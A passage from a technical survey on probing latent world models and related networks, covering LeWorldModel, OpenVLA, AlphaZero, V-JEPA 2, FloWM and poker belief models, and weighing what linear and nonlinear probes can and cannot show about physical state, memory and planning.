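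| Cube, joint angles | 0.706 / 0.742 | 0.695 / 0.728 | 0.808 / 0.870 |
| Cube, joint velocities | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Cube, gripper yaw | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Cube, cube yaw | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

Positions are easy to read from all three models. LeWorldModel beats PLDM on nearly every variable, although its training never mentions any of them.

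LeWorldModel's low scores on joint velocity are unsurprising, because its encoder receives one frame at a time. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* describes a fairer test, in which a neural-network probe receives three consecutive embeddings. DINO-WM's much higher velocity scores are harder to explain. Maes and colleagues credit its large-scale pretraining, but a still image doesn't show motion. A scripted controller generated the recordings, so the arm's speed may be partly predictable from its pose.

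Rotation is the hardest property to read, and Maes and colleagues suggest that fine rotational detail is hard to fit into a compact embedding, however the model learns. A later rerun casts doubt on this explanation. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained PLDM and read the cube's yaw from it with correlations of 0.742 and 0.904, compared with 0.061 and 0.106 in the original table. Different settings may explain the gap. Maes and colleagues gave zero weight to PLDM's inverse-dynamics term, which trains the model to infer the action taken between two frames, while Zhang and colleagues used PLDM's official configuration. Whatever the cause, the rerun shows that an embedding can preserve the cube's rotation from the image.

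How well a probe reads joint angles depends on how the angles are described, just as it did with discs in Othello. In the same rerun, a linear probe predicted Reacher's joint positions from LeWorldModel with a correlation of only 0.586. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, instead predicted the sines and cosines of the joint angles with a linear probe and reached an R² of 0.999. The two teams trained their models separately, but most of the gap probably arises because raw angles jump in value at a full turn.

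### Two-Room, where readable state wasn't enough

Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, and LeWorldModel matches or beats PLDM on every probe there, but it reaches the goal less often. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the original paper's success rates as 87% for LeWorldModel, 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM. The standard test has 50 start–goal pairs, so a ten-point difference is only five trials. But Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 test problems and found a larger gap, with 74.9% for LeWorldModel and 93.7% for PLDM. Neural-network probes on the two models had the same correlation, 0.999, and the linear probes were close, at 0.950 and 0.960.

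A model can also have better probe scores but plan less successfully. On OGBench-Cube, Zhang and colleagues could read every physical variable more accurately from PLDM than from LeWorldModel, but PLDM succeeded in 57.3% of trials and LeWorldModel in 64.1%. On Reacher, PLDM again had better probe scores but a lower success rate, 64.3% against 79.9%.

Readable physical state still seems to matter for planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, a version of LeWorldModel without the loss term that prevents collapse had an R² of −6.14 for the physical state on Push-T and succeeded in 2% of trials, compared with 49% for the original.

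Maes and colleagues offer two explanations for the Two-Room result. The first is that the model's predictions or the planning procedure may be at fault. The second is that the anti-collapse term may be a poor fit for such a simple world, because it spreads the embeddings out in 192 dimensions when only two numbers, the dot's coordinates, change much.

### Readable, but with little effect on distance

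The second explanation makes sense because the planner ranks plans by their squared distance to the goal's embedding, so a variable can influence the choice of plan only if it affects that distance.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the agent's position $a$ and a tenth of the block's position $b$:

$$z = (a,\; 0.1\,b)$$

The goal is $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and the planner is comparing two plans:

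| Plan | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | $0.2^2 + 0^2 = 0.04$ |
| B | 0 | 1 | $0^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.01$ |

The planner chooses Plan B, which leaves the block a full unit away from where it should be, over Plan A, which places it exactly, because the planner's cost weights all the numbers equally. A linear probe learns a separate weight for each number, so it could still read the block's position perfectly by multiplying the second number by 10. With 2,800 frames and a block position of variance 1, the ridge penalty in *GOLeWM* would shrink that weight by only about 3%.

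Hu and colleagues generalize this. If embeddings have variance $\lambda_j$ along principal direction $j$, that direction contributes $2\lambda_j$ on average to the squared distance between two random embeddings, a contribution they call the direction's metric leverage. In the example, the block supplies about 1% of the average squared distance if $a$ and $b$ vary equally and independently. Hu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can be exact even when the correlation between embedding distances and physical state distances is arbitrarily close to zero.

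LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term discourages this kind of shrinking, because it pushes the embeddings to vary equally in every direction. But the state can also be diluted. If $d_q$ of $d_z$ equally varying, independent directions hold the state and the rest hold other things, the formula in Hu and colleagues' proof reduces to

$$\text{correlation} = \sqrt{d_q / d_z}$$

With 192 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for the two coordinates in Two-Room and 0.18 for the six variables that Hu and colleagues chose for Push-T. On held-out pairs of frames, they measured rank correlations of 0.41 in Two-Room and 0.13 on Push-T. So dilution could explain the weak correlation on Push-T, but in Two-Room the position must influence more than two directions. DINO-WM's correlations were much higher, at 0.85 in Two-Room and 0.70 on Push-T.

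A planner can also fail because the model predicts the wrong outcome. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates this problem from that of uninformative distances between embeddings. For each of 64 starting points per task, the study ranked 300 action sequences twice by distance to the goal, first using the model's predicted outcome and then using its embedding of the actual outcome in the simulator. With LeWorldModel, the second ranking agreed better with the true physical error on Push-T, Reacher and Two-Room, so prediction errors were part of the problem there. On OGBench-Cube, both rankings had a correlation near zero with the physical error. The distances themselves were uninformative, so better predictions alone wouldn't have fixed the ranking. Hu and colleagues also measured a correlation of 0.00 for LeWorldModel on this task.

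### Changing the distances

To test whether distances matter, Hu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with an extra loss, a method they call SCALE. Each training step samples 4,096 pairs of frames and computes the squared distance between the two frames in each pair, both in the embedding and in the physical state. The extra loss is 1 minus the correlation between these two sets of distances. SCALE requires the simulator's state only during training and doesn't change the planner.

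They also trained a control model with an extra output, or head, that predicts the physical state from the embedding. The head makes the state easier to read but does not directly constrain distances. The table gives each model's distance correlation and then its planning success. In the PointMaze task, a ball moves through a maze.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With state head | With SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
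| Two-Room | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.77; 92.7% |
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.77; 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.53; 81.4% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.56; 70.8% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.80; 83.4% |

The success rates are averages over search budgets of 30 to 9,000 imagined rollouts per plan, which is partly why they are lower than in the original paper.

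The result is clearest in Two-Room. A linear probe could already read the dot's position with an R² of 0.995, so the state head added little information and success barely changed. Changing the distances raised success by 10 points, but SCALE also cut the model's prediction error by 21%, so the distances may not account for the whole gain.

On Push-T, the state head did slightly better than SCALE even though it left the distance correlation low. It raised the linear probe's average R² from 0.92 to 0.98, and this extra precision may have helped. DINO-WM's results also show that a good distance correlation isn't enough on Push-T. Its correlation was 0.70, but its prediction error was eight times LeWorldModel's and its success rate was only 51.7%.

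On OGBench-Cube, LeWorldModel had a problem with the gripper's yaw $\varphi$ as well as with distances. Hu and colleagues described the yaw by $\cos 2\varphi$ and $\sin 2\varphi$, because the gripper looks the same after half a turn. Even with this symmetry accounted for, a linear probe on LeWorldModel had an R² of only 0.76 for the cosine and −0.26 for the sine. Both the state head and SCALE raised the two scores to about 0.99, so it is hard to say how much of SCALE's 6.5-point gain came from the distances. Many of the trials were also probably easy, since LeWorldModel succeeded in 55% of them with only 30 rollouts per plan.

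Even true physical distance can mislead a planner. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty. Distance-based scores penalise detours that are sometimes necessary, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports another problem with distant goals in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, where the distance between learned embeddings levels off as physical distance grows, so the planner can hardly distinguish a far state from a farther one.

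### Making the robot's state and its changes readable

In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for information about the robot itself that LeWorldModel's embeddings lack. On OGBench-Cube, the gripper's yaw could be predicted from single embeddings with a correlation of at most 0.11, while a linear probe predicted the joint angles with a correlation of 0.71. Changes between frames were only partly readable from pairs of consecutive embeddings. For example, the correlation for the gripper's velocity was 0.44 with a linear probe and 0.47 with a neural network.

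The proposed remedy, physical state grounding, adds two heads during training. One predicts the robot's state from a single embedding, and the other predicts how much each joint angle changed between two embeddings up to three steps apart. Both heads are discarded after training. With this change, the gripper's yaw became readable, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

Probes should score well when training rewards a model for predicting the very variables they look for. *PhyLatent* acknowledges this about its own probes and treats them as a measure of readability rather than as independent validation. Planning is a more demanding test, and the grounded embeddings did better there too. After five passes through the planner's training data, the success rate was 95.0% with the grounded embeddings and 80.7% with LeWorldModel's, which reached only 89.7% after 100 passes. On a real two-armed robot,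 control policies built on the grounded encoder succeeded in 79.3% of trials, averaged over three tasks, compared with 60.0% for those built on LeWorldModel's.

Training with one head at a time gave a surprising result. The probe columns give average correlations for linear probes:

| Extra training | Robot state | Change between frames | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeWorldModel) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% |
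| State head only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% |
| Change head only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% |
| Both heads | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% |

Choosing between the state-head and change-head models by their probe scores would have selected the worse planner. The state head improved both probe scores but hardly changed planning. The change head accounted for most of the gain in planning, although it improved the probe scores much less.

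The planner probably explains this. Here it is a small neural network that takes the current embedding and the goal's embedding and outputs an action. The change head also takes two embeddings and estimates how the robot moved between them, so training with it prepares the encoder for the planner's task. Because this planner learns its own weights, it can amplify a faint signal as a probe does, so Yan and colleagues' results don't test whether distances between embeddings matter.

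Liu and colleagues used physical state together with the ordinary distance-based planner. They replaced LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term with two heads that take pairs of consecutive embeddings. One head predicts the action and the other predicts the physical state. With both heads, success rose from LeWorldModel's 87% to 100% in Two-Room and from 74% to 87% on OGBench-Cube. The action head alone reached 94% and 85%, so adding the state head contributed 6 and 2 percentage points. On Reacher, adding the state head raised success from 63% to 85%, about the same as LeWorldModel's 86%.

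### OpenVLA, a policy without a prediction objective

OpenVLA is a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement of the robot's arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and was never trained to predict how the arm's movement would change the scene. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether it had nevertheless learned a state-transition function, a rule for how the environment changes.

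They averaged the embeddings of all the image patches in a frame to get one vector $e_t$, and defined the change over the next $K$ steps as

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

Molinari and colleagues then trained linear and neural-network probes to predict this change from OpenVLA's hidden states at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The data came from 400 episodes of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The best probes had a test R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps. Probes trained on the embedding $e_t$ alone did worse in every setting.

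The comparison is essential because the label contains $e_t$. An embedding far from the average will tend to move back towards it, so $e_t$ predicts part of the change without any knowledge of robots. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $e_t$ and $e_{t+K}$, and both vary equally, a linear probe on $e_t$ gets

$$R^2 = \frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

As $K$ grows, $\rho$ falls and the R² that a probe can get from $e_t$ alone rises towards 0.5. Molinari and colleagues attribute the higher scores at longer horizons to a better signal-to-noise ratio, but this effect would also produce them. In their permutation tests, all 123 probes with a positive R² beat versions trained on shuffled labels, but a probe that used only $e_t$ could have done so too.

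The advantage over the embedding baseline is better evidence, though the comparison somewhat favored the hidden-state probes. The researchers chose the best probe from four layers, which gave the hidden-state probes more chances to score well, and 12 of the 16 selected probes took the embedding as an input along with the hidden state.

If the advantage holds up, OpenVLA's hidden states contain information about how the scene is about to change that is harder to extract from its input embedding. OpenVLA could have this information without having learned a transition function. Its hidden states produce the arm's next movement, so they presumably encode it, and a probe that can read the movement could itself learn how that movement usually changes the picture. A stronger baseline would give the probe both the current embedding and the chosen action. If the hidden states still did better, that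 would suggest that OpenVLA computes some of the action's effects.

Training seems to have made the change easier to read. An early checkpoint gave little evidence of the effect, and its embeddings sometimes did better than its hidden states. But versions fine-tuned on LIBERO itself also gave weaker evidence than the general model. If OpenVLA controlled the arm by predicting consequences, one might expect fine-tuning on these tasks to strengthen the effect.

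The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether OpenVLA uses this information to choose its actions. It also didn't compare different actions from the same state. A transition function should give a different outcome for each action, including actions the policy would never choose.

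## Following a concept through layers and through time

Concept tracking follows the readout of one concept across the layers of a network, the time steps of an episode, or the course of training, which gives a curve instead of a single score. If a probe reads a ball's position from layer 8, a curve over the layers can show whether the network made the position easier to read or merely passed it on from its input. A curve over time can show whether the network still encodes the position after the ball disappears from view.

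Researchers need to train a new probe at each layer to follow a concept through the network, because its direction in the hidden state can change between layers. They can follow the concept through time by applying a single probe to every time step. If the probe's score drops at later steps, the information may have faded or the network may have started to store it differently. A second probe trained only on those steps would help distinguish the two cases.

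### What, when and where in AlphaZero

The practice of plotting a concept across layers and training comes from *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which studied a chess program that learned only by playing against itself. Its "what–when–where plots" show what concept a probe can read, when in training it becomes readable, and where in the network. AlphaZero uses a convolutional network of 20 blocks rather than a transformer, but each block adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer layer does, so the same plots work for transformers.

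The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every combination of concept, layer and saved version of the network. They trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. The concepts included parts of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and 116 that the researchers coded themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

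Two edges of each plot are baselines: layer 0, which is the input, and training step 0, when the network has random weights. If a score rises above both, training has changed the layers in between so that a weighted sum can recover the concept more easily.

Many concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network until about training step 32,000 of a million. In later training, their scores rose over roughly the first ten blocks and then levelled off. One exception was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, which involves looking ahead and became steadily more readable through the whole network.

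Some concepts became less readable later in training or in deeper layers. As AlphaZero got stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read and then harder, perhaps because AlphaZero came to assess threats differently. Another Stockfish concept, imbalance, was readable in early layers but not in the last one. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from a set of concepts, imbalance had a weight near zero. A concept can therefore be easy to read partway through a network and have little to do with its output.

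AlphaZero's play changed over the same period. The version saved at step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, and the network settled on standard opening moves between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The timing suggests that the concepts and the play are related, but too much changes during those steps to link any one concept to any one habit of play. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) warn that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They also repeated the analysis on a second training run and found that concepts developed in much the same way.

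### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) followed physical variables through the layers of two video transformers, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 by reconstructing the hidden pixels. The study examined only their encoders, which take in a whole clip at once and receive no actions.

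The first test used pairs of videos that differ at a single moment, when an object in one of them does something impossible, such as vanishing, changing shape or reversing its path. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, linear probes could barely tell possible from impossible in the early layers. About a third of the way through, their accuracy jumped from around 50% to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated the model. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

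To find out which variables appear at this point, Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 short clips of a ball rolling across a floor in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers and, in a second set of clips, the size of its acceleration just as early. They could read its direction reliably only from the one-third point, which the paper calls the "Physics Emergence Zone".

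The choice of description matters here too. If $r$ is the speed and $\theta$ the direction, the usual components of velocity are

$$v_x = r\cos\theta, \qquad v_y = r\sin\theta$$

Each component mixes the two, so probes for $v_x$ and $v_y$ alone could not have shown that speed is readable first.

The early layers already contain signals about direction, so "emergence" is a slightly misleading word for how direction becomes readable deeper in the network. These early signals are scattered and tied to particular places in the picture. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction became readable from individual patches between layers 7 and 8. Around the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame started to work on the other half. The network seems to turn many local signals into one that is available everywhere. The transition also appeared in videos with several objects, but the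 probes were far less accurate there.

Direction has a circular code. Joseph and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c\cos\theta + \beta_s\sin\theta$$

A neuron that fits this equation is most active for one preferred direction, and its activity falls off smoothly on either side. The neurons' preferred directions cover the full 360°, so together the neurons form a ring. Unlike a raw angle, this code has no jump at a full turn. Speed does not wrap around, and the researchers found no ring for it.

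### The case against a compact physics state

A video game's physics engine stores an object's motion as a few numbers and uses them for everything that depends on motion. Joseph and colleagues argue that these encoders don't work this way.

They argue, in part, that direction takes up too much of the hidden state. They trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the hidden state it used, and repeated this with new probes until the probes failed, which took roughly 40 to 50 rounds in the middle layers. They also tried to change the direction that a probe would read. Shifting the hidden state along a single probe's weights left the readout more than 80° from the target on average. Shifting it along the weights of 20 probes together reduced the error to 12°, as measured by a separate probe trained on different clips.

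They also looked for reuse. If V-JEPA 2 judged whether an event was possible by consulting the direction of motion, the probes for the two should rely on overlapping parts of the hidden state. The direction probes covered 7% to 13% of the space used by the possible-or-impossible probes. For unrelated subspaces, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the direction probes span and $d$ is the size of the hidden state. With $k$ between 66 and 136 and $d = 1{,}024$, this comes to between 6% and 13%, so the overlap was no greater than chance.

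Both findings are weaker than they look. Each direction probe had only about 310 training clips, fewer than the 1,024 numbers in a hidden state. A probe fitted to so few examples will only approximate the direction the network uses, so removing it leaves some of the signal for the next probe to detect. This may account for some of the 40 to 50 rounds. A network that stores many copies of one compact variable could also require many rounds. The overlap test compares probes trained on very different videos, a ball seen from above and staged scenes with several objects, and the network might encode motion differently in each.

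The two abilities do share some mechanisms. Attention heads that look at nearby patches and moments appear at the one-third point. Blocking attention there to anything within three time steps cut accuracy on impossible events from 78.3% to 51.9%, about chance, and lowered the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.83. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. But a clip has just eight time steps in the encoder, so the block left a patch in the middle of the clip with only one step to attend to. The result therefore shows that judging events requires comparing moments, but not that it depends on the short-range heads in particular.

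The evidence counts against a small set of reusable motion variables in these two encoders. We can infer much less from it about models that predict the results of actions. Joseph and colleagues didn't probe V-JEPA 2's predictor, and they note that models that generate video step by step may be organised differently.

### Why hidden objects are the decisive test

While a ball stays in view, a network can compute its position from each frame alone, so a probe could track the ball perfectly even if the network kept no information from earlier frames. Once the ball passes behind a wall, the current frame no longer shows its position, and reading it out correctly requires information from earlier frames.

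To track a moving object while it is hidden, a network needs to remember more than where the object was last seen. An object last seen at position $x$ with velocity $v$ will be at $x + kv$ after $k$ steps, unless it hits something, so the network has to retain both quantities in some form and compute the new position. The last visible position is therefore a sensible baseline, since it is correct only for objects that stay still. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) gives the example of a car approaching from behind, which doesn't affect what you see now but may speed past in a few seconds.

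Prediction error is a poor substitute for reading a model's memory directly. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes tests with filmed tricks in which an object leaves a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of motion in the picture, not the moment that people found surprising. The model may have had no expectation about the object, or it may have had one that the error didn't reveal. The researchers therefore built a probe that reads the predictor's state and chooses between two alternatives, so chance accuracy is 50%. They also ran the probe on an object that the video had never shown, to check whether it favoured one answer regardless of the video.

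### FloWM's memory of unseen blocks

McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, probed FloWM, the model introduced in *Flow Equivariant World Models*, for the positions of moving objects that had left the camera's view. In a simulated room, six blocks of different colours slide across a floor of square cells and bounce off the walls, while an agent moves around with a camera that covers only 60°. FloWM receives 70 frames with the agent's actions, followed by 70 actions without frames. At each step without a frame, the probe's task is to identify the exact cell of every block. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

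FloWM is a hybrid. Its memory is a map of the floor, a 33×33 grid with 256 learned features per cell, and a transformer writes frames into the map. The memory holds five copies of the grid, one for stationary blocks and one for each of four directions at a speed of one cell per step. Each step has up to four parts:

1. Every copy shifts by its own velocity, and all of them shift or rotate to compensate for the agent's movement.
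2. A small convolution mixes the copies, so that a block can change copies when it bounces.
3. When there are no more real frames, a decoder draws the frame that the camera would see.
4. The transformer writes the latest frame, real or drawn, into the 177 cells in front of the agent.

The designers built in the shifts, so the transformer doesn't have to learn to move hidden blocks.

McMillen and Yilmaz read this memory with two probes. The single-cell probe applies the same weighted sum to each cell's features separately. It has 1,282 parameters, about one for each of the cell's features across the five copies. It can find a block only if the memory stores the block in the right cell and in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The convolutional probe takes the whole grid as input and has 7.06 million parameters for each colour of block, more than half as many as FloWM has.

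They also ran a conventional tracker for comparison. It stores each block's position and velocity as numbers and gets the positions from the simulator, with a pixel of noise. Because it doesn't work from images, it serves only as a reference point. The table shows how often each method identified the right cell. "In view" means the block would have been visible to the camera, although no method received any frames at this stage.

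| Method | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell probe on FloWM | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Convolutional probe on FloWM | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Tracker with positions from the simulator | 90.9% | 90.8% |

The probes score similarly on blocks in view, but differ by more than 22 points on hidden blocks, which are the ones that matter for memory. About a quarter of the hidden blocks that the convolutional probe finds can be detected only with information from neighbouring cells or a nonlinear combination of features.

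One explanation is that FloWM's record of a hidden block is spread over several cells, which the larger probe combines. The other is that the memory has the block in the wrong place and the probe corrects the error. For example, if the block has passed through a wall in the memory, a probe that sees the whole grid could learn where the walls are and work out where the block should have bounced. Most of the 89% would be due to FloWM if the first explanation is right, but under the second, the probe would account for some of it.

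The experiment can't settle this because the probes differ both in how much of the grid they take as input and in how much they can compute. A weighted sum over a 3×3 neighbourhood would test the first difference, and a small neural network on a single cell would test the second. An untrained FloWM would also be a good control. Its built-in shifts would still carry whatever features it wrote, so probing it would show how much a 7-million-parameter probe can do without learned memory.

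The 66% measures only how often the memory holds an explicit position. FloWM's decoder presumably combines many cells when it draws a frame, so information spread over neighbouring cells could still affect its predictions. The 89% is not a firm upper limit, because McMillen and Yilmaz had to rebuild the convolutional probe from its description, and their version found 90% of all blocks, compared with 96% in the original paper.

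### How drawing a frame makes the memory easier to read

The convolutional probe scored 8 points higher on blocks in the camera's field of view than on those outside it, which is odd because FloWM was receiving no frames. Recency doesn't explain the gap, since blocks in view still scored 7.5 points higher when compared with blocks last seen equally long ago. Accuracy also rose from 89.6% to 94.2% when a block entered the field of view. The tracker showed neither effect.

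McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the advantage to the last part of FloWM's cycle, in which the model writes its own drawing back into memory. The drawing comes from the memory, so it adds no information about where a block is. But the transformer stores the drawn block in the same format as a real one, and that format may be easier for a probe to read. They tested this directly by reading the memory just before each write, but the result was inconclusive. They had trained the probe on memories read after the write, and it did worse on the earlier memories even for blocks that had never left view.

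Token world models raise the same problem. During a rollout, IRIS takes its own predicted codes as input, so a probe that finds the ball at step 15 may be detecting it in the codes IRIS predicted at step 14. Scoring the probe separately on hidden objects avoids this.

### Motion outside the built-in velocities

McMillen and Yilmaz then let the blocks move diagonally or two cells per step. None of FloWM's five copies matches either motion. The table gives accuracy for blocks out of view.

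| Method | Two cells per step | Diagonal | Built-in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 4.2% | 3.5% | 72.7% |
| FloWM fine-tuned on the new motion | 13.0% | 11.0% | 39.1% |
| FloWM retrained on the new motion | 9.4% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Tracker limited to speeds of 0 or 1 | 4.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Tracker that also allows a speed of 2 | 93.9% | 94.1% | 91.0% |

FloWM lost nearly all the blocks that moved in unfamiliar ways. In principle, the convolution that mixes the copies of the grid could have compensated, since it can move a block's features by one cell, but training on the new motion didn't make it do so. The designers' solution would be to add a copy for each velocity, which would take 25 copies.

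The rows for FloWM aren't strictly comparable, because the probe for the released model was trained on the original motion. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained a probe for that model on the new motion, it found only 18.6% of blocks with built-in velocities and 2.1% of the diagonal ones. Compared with those scores, fine-tuning improved both. The low scores in the second and third rows may also be partly due to overfitted probes. The collapse is real, though, because the error in FloWM's predicted frames, which is measured without a probe, was 23 times higher on the new motion. The retraining result is the least certain, because it comes from a single run and the same recipe also fell short of the published model on the original motion.

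The tracker also depends on assumptions about motion. It rounds each block's speed along each axis to an allowed value, because small errors add up while a block is hidden. If the estimated speed is off by 0.05 cells per step, the position is off by a whole cell after 20 steps. The tracker found only 47% of hidden blocks in the original setting without rounding, and it lost almost all of the fast blocks when the allowed speeds were wrong.

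FloWM did better than the tracker on blocks that appeared in only one frame before prediction began. The tracker had no way to estimate the velocity of these blocks. At long gaps, it found 0.6% of them, while FloWM found 30.2%. When FloWM placed such a block in one of the four possible directions, the direction was right 89% of the time. The researchers don't know what clue in a single frame FloWM uses.

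### Unseen events in generated videos

Larger video models have similar trouble with hidden change, judging by their output. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, built a benchmark called WRBench that turns the camera away from an event and then back. If a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, it should be on the bed when the camera returns. The team tested 23 models on 9,600 videos and concluded that the models tend to resume an event from where it was when the camera turned away.

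Many videos were unusable as tests because the model ignored the camera instruction or the target did not come back clearly enough to judge. Only 2,073 videos avoided both problems. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a similar failure by the video generator Seedance 2.5, which was supposed to hide some objects behind a moving screen but drew an oversized screen that passed through an empty part of the scene.

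For the videos that passed, another AI model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the target had ended up in the right state. Most generators scored between 0.55 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scale didn't help. The video model Wan scored 0.621 with 14 billion parameters and 0.657 with 1.3 billion. Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than changes of location. Gen3C, which keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene, scored 0.711 on relocations and 0.559 on changes in place. Its record preserves where surfaces were but can't supply a change that happened off camera.

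These scores don't prove that the hidden interval causes the errors. Gen3C scored 0.640 overall for the state of returning targets and 0.558 for the state of targets in view. The two scores come from different sets of videos, but they suggest that some models get events wrong even when the target is visible. Comparing videos of the same event from a still camera and from one that turns away would isolate the effect of hiding it.

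An output test also cannot show where in the model the failure occurred. The model may have failed to update its representation of the event, updated it but rendered it badly, or stored the necessary information but failed to retrieve it.

Wu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models*, argue that this last problem is common in long videos. A transformer that generates video keeps a cache of earlier frames. For each frame, the cache holds keys, which determine how much attention the frame gets, and values, which are the content that attention retrieves. Many models mark a frame's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its keys, a method called rotary position embedding. Each pair contributes to the attention score

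$$a = \mathrm{Re}\left(A\, e^{i\theta\delta}\right)$$

where $A$ depends on the content, $\delta$ is how many steps ago the frame occurred, and $\theta$ is how fast the pair rotates. In the game simulator Matrix-Game-2, training covers values of $\delta$ only up to 5. A pair with $\theta = 0.1$ would turn by at most 0.5 radians during training, but a frame from 40 steps ago would turn it by 4. The frame may still be in the cache, but the network has never learned to interpret that angle.

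Their remedy, WorldTrace, gives old frames artificial positions within the trained range. They tested it by having the simulated player leave a place and return, then measuring how closely the new view matched the old one. On the longest of three out-and-back trips, similarity was 0.750 with WorldTrace and 0.422 with the default method.

The default method deletes old frames, so this comparison doesn't show that stored frames were unreachable. Wu and colleagues found that valid positions weren't enough, since averaging old frames into summaries at valid positions gave a mean similarity of 0.576, slightly below the default's 0.587, while keeping selected frames whole gave 0.715. The main comparisons don't include the direct test, which would keep those same frames at their original positions, but the argument from the rotation angles is still a good reason to expect trouble.

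A probe may be able to read a hidden object's position from the cached state of the frame that last showed the object, but this shows only that the model stored the position. Testing whether that information reaches the next prediction requires probing the hidden state at the current step.

### Probing for a belief

An agent can usually work out the position of a hidden block from what it has already seen, but in poker a network can only estimate how likely each of an opponent's possible hands is. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for such estimates in a model the size of GPT-2. They trained it to fill in missing parts of written records of more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em.

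If $H_t$ is the record so far and $z$ is one possible arrangement of the hidden cards, the probability of the next token is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid H_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z, H_t)\; p(z \mid H_t)$$

The last factor is the belief, which is the probability an observer would assign to each possible state given what it has seen. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so all the probability falls on one arrangement and the belief is the same as the fact. In poker, the two differ and need different labels. The opponent's actual cards are a fact about the true state, but they are the wrong label for a belief because even a perfect player often couldn't name them from what it has seen.

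Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. The probability of seeing two heads and then a tail is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ if the coin is biased and $0.5^3 = 0.125$ if it is fair. After those flips, the right belief is a 50.6% chance that the coin is biased. A probe trained to predict which coin it is would do little better than chance at this point, even if the network had computed the belief exactly. The probe should instead be trained to predict the 50.6%.

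Kamel and colleagues probed for a fact, the rank of a player's hand (such as a pair), and for a quantity related to belief, the player's equity, or chance of winning. The rank follows from cards in the record. A linear probe got it right about 80% of the time and a small neural network about 98%. They estimated equity by simulation. To probe for it, they hid everyone's cards except the first player's and trained a neural network, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates, corresponding to an R² of at most 0.35.

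Both readouts were strongest in the first few layers and weakened with depth, the reverse of the pattern for direction in V-JEPA 2. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what helps to predict the next token. But a concept that is most readable in the first layers may be available almost directly from the input. Equity depends heavily on the player's own cards and those on the table, so a neural network could estimate it from the cards alone. The study doesn't report scores for an untrained model, which would show how much of the 0.59 comes from the input.

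The paper's probe results also don't quite fit its theory. The paper proves that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the beliefs about hidden states. If the model stored those beliefs directly, a linear probe should be able to read the chance of winning, but the result for equity comes from a nonlinear probe. The model might store beliefs in another form, such as log odds, which would let it update them by adding each new piece of evidence.

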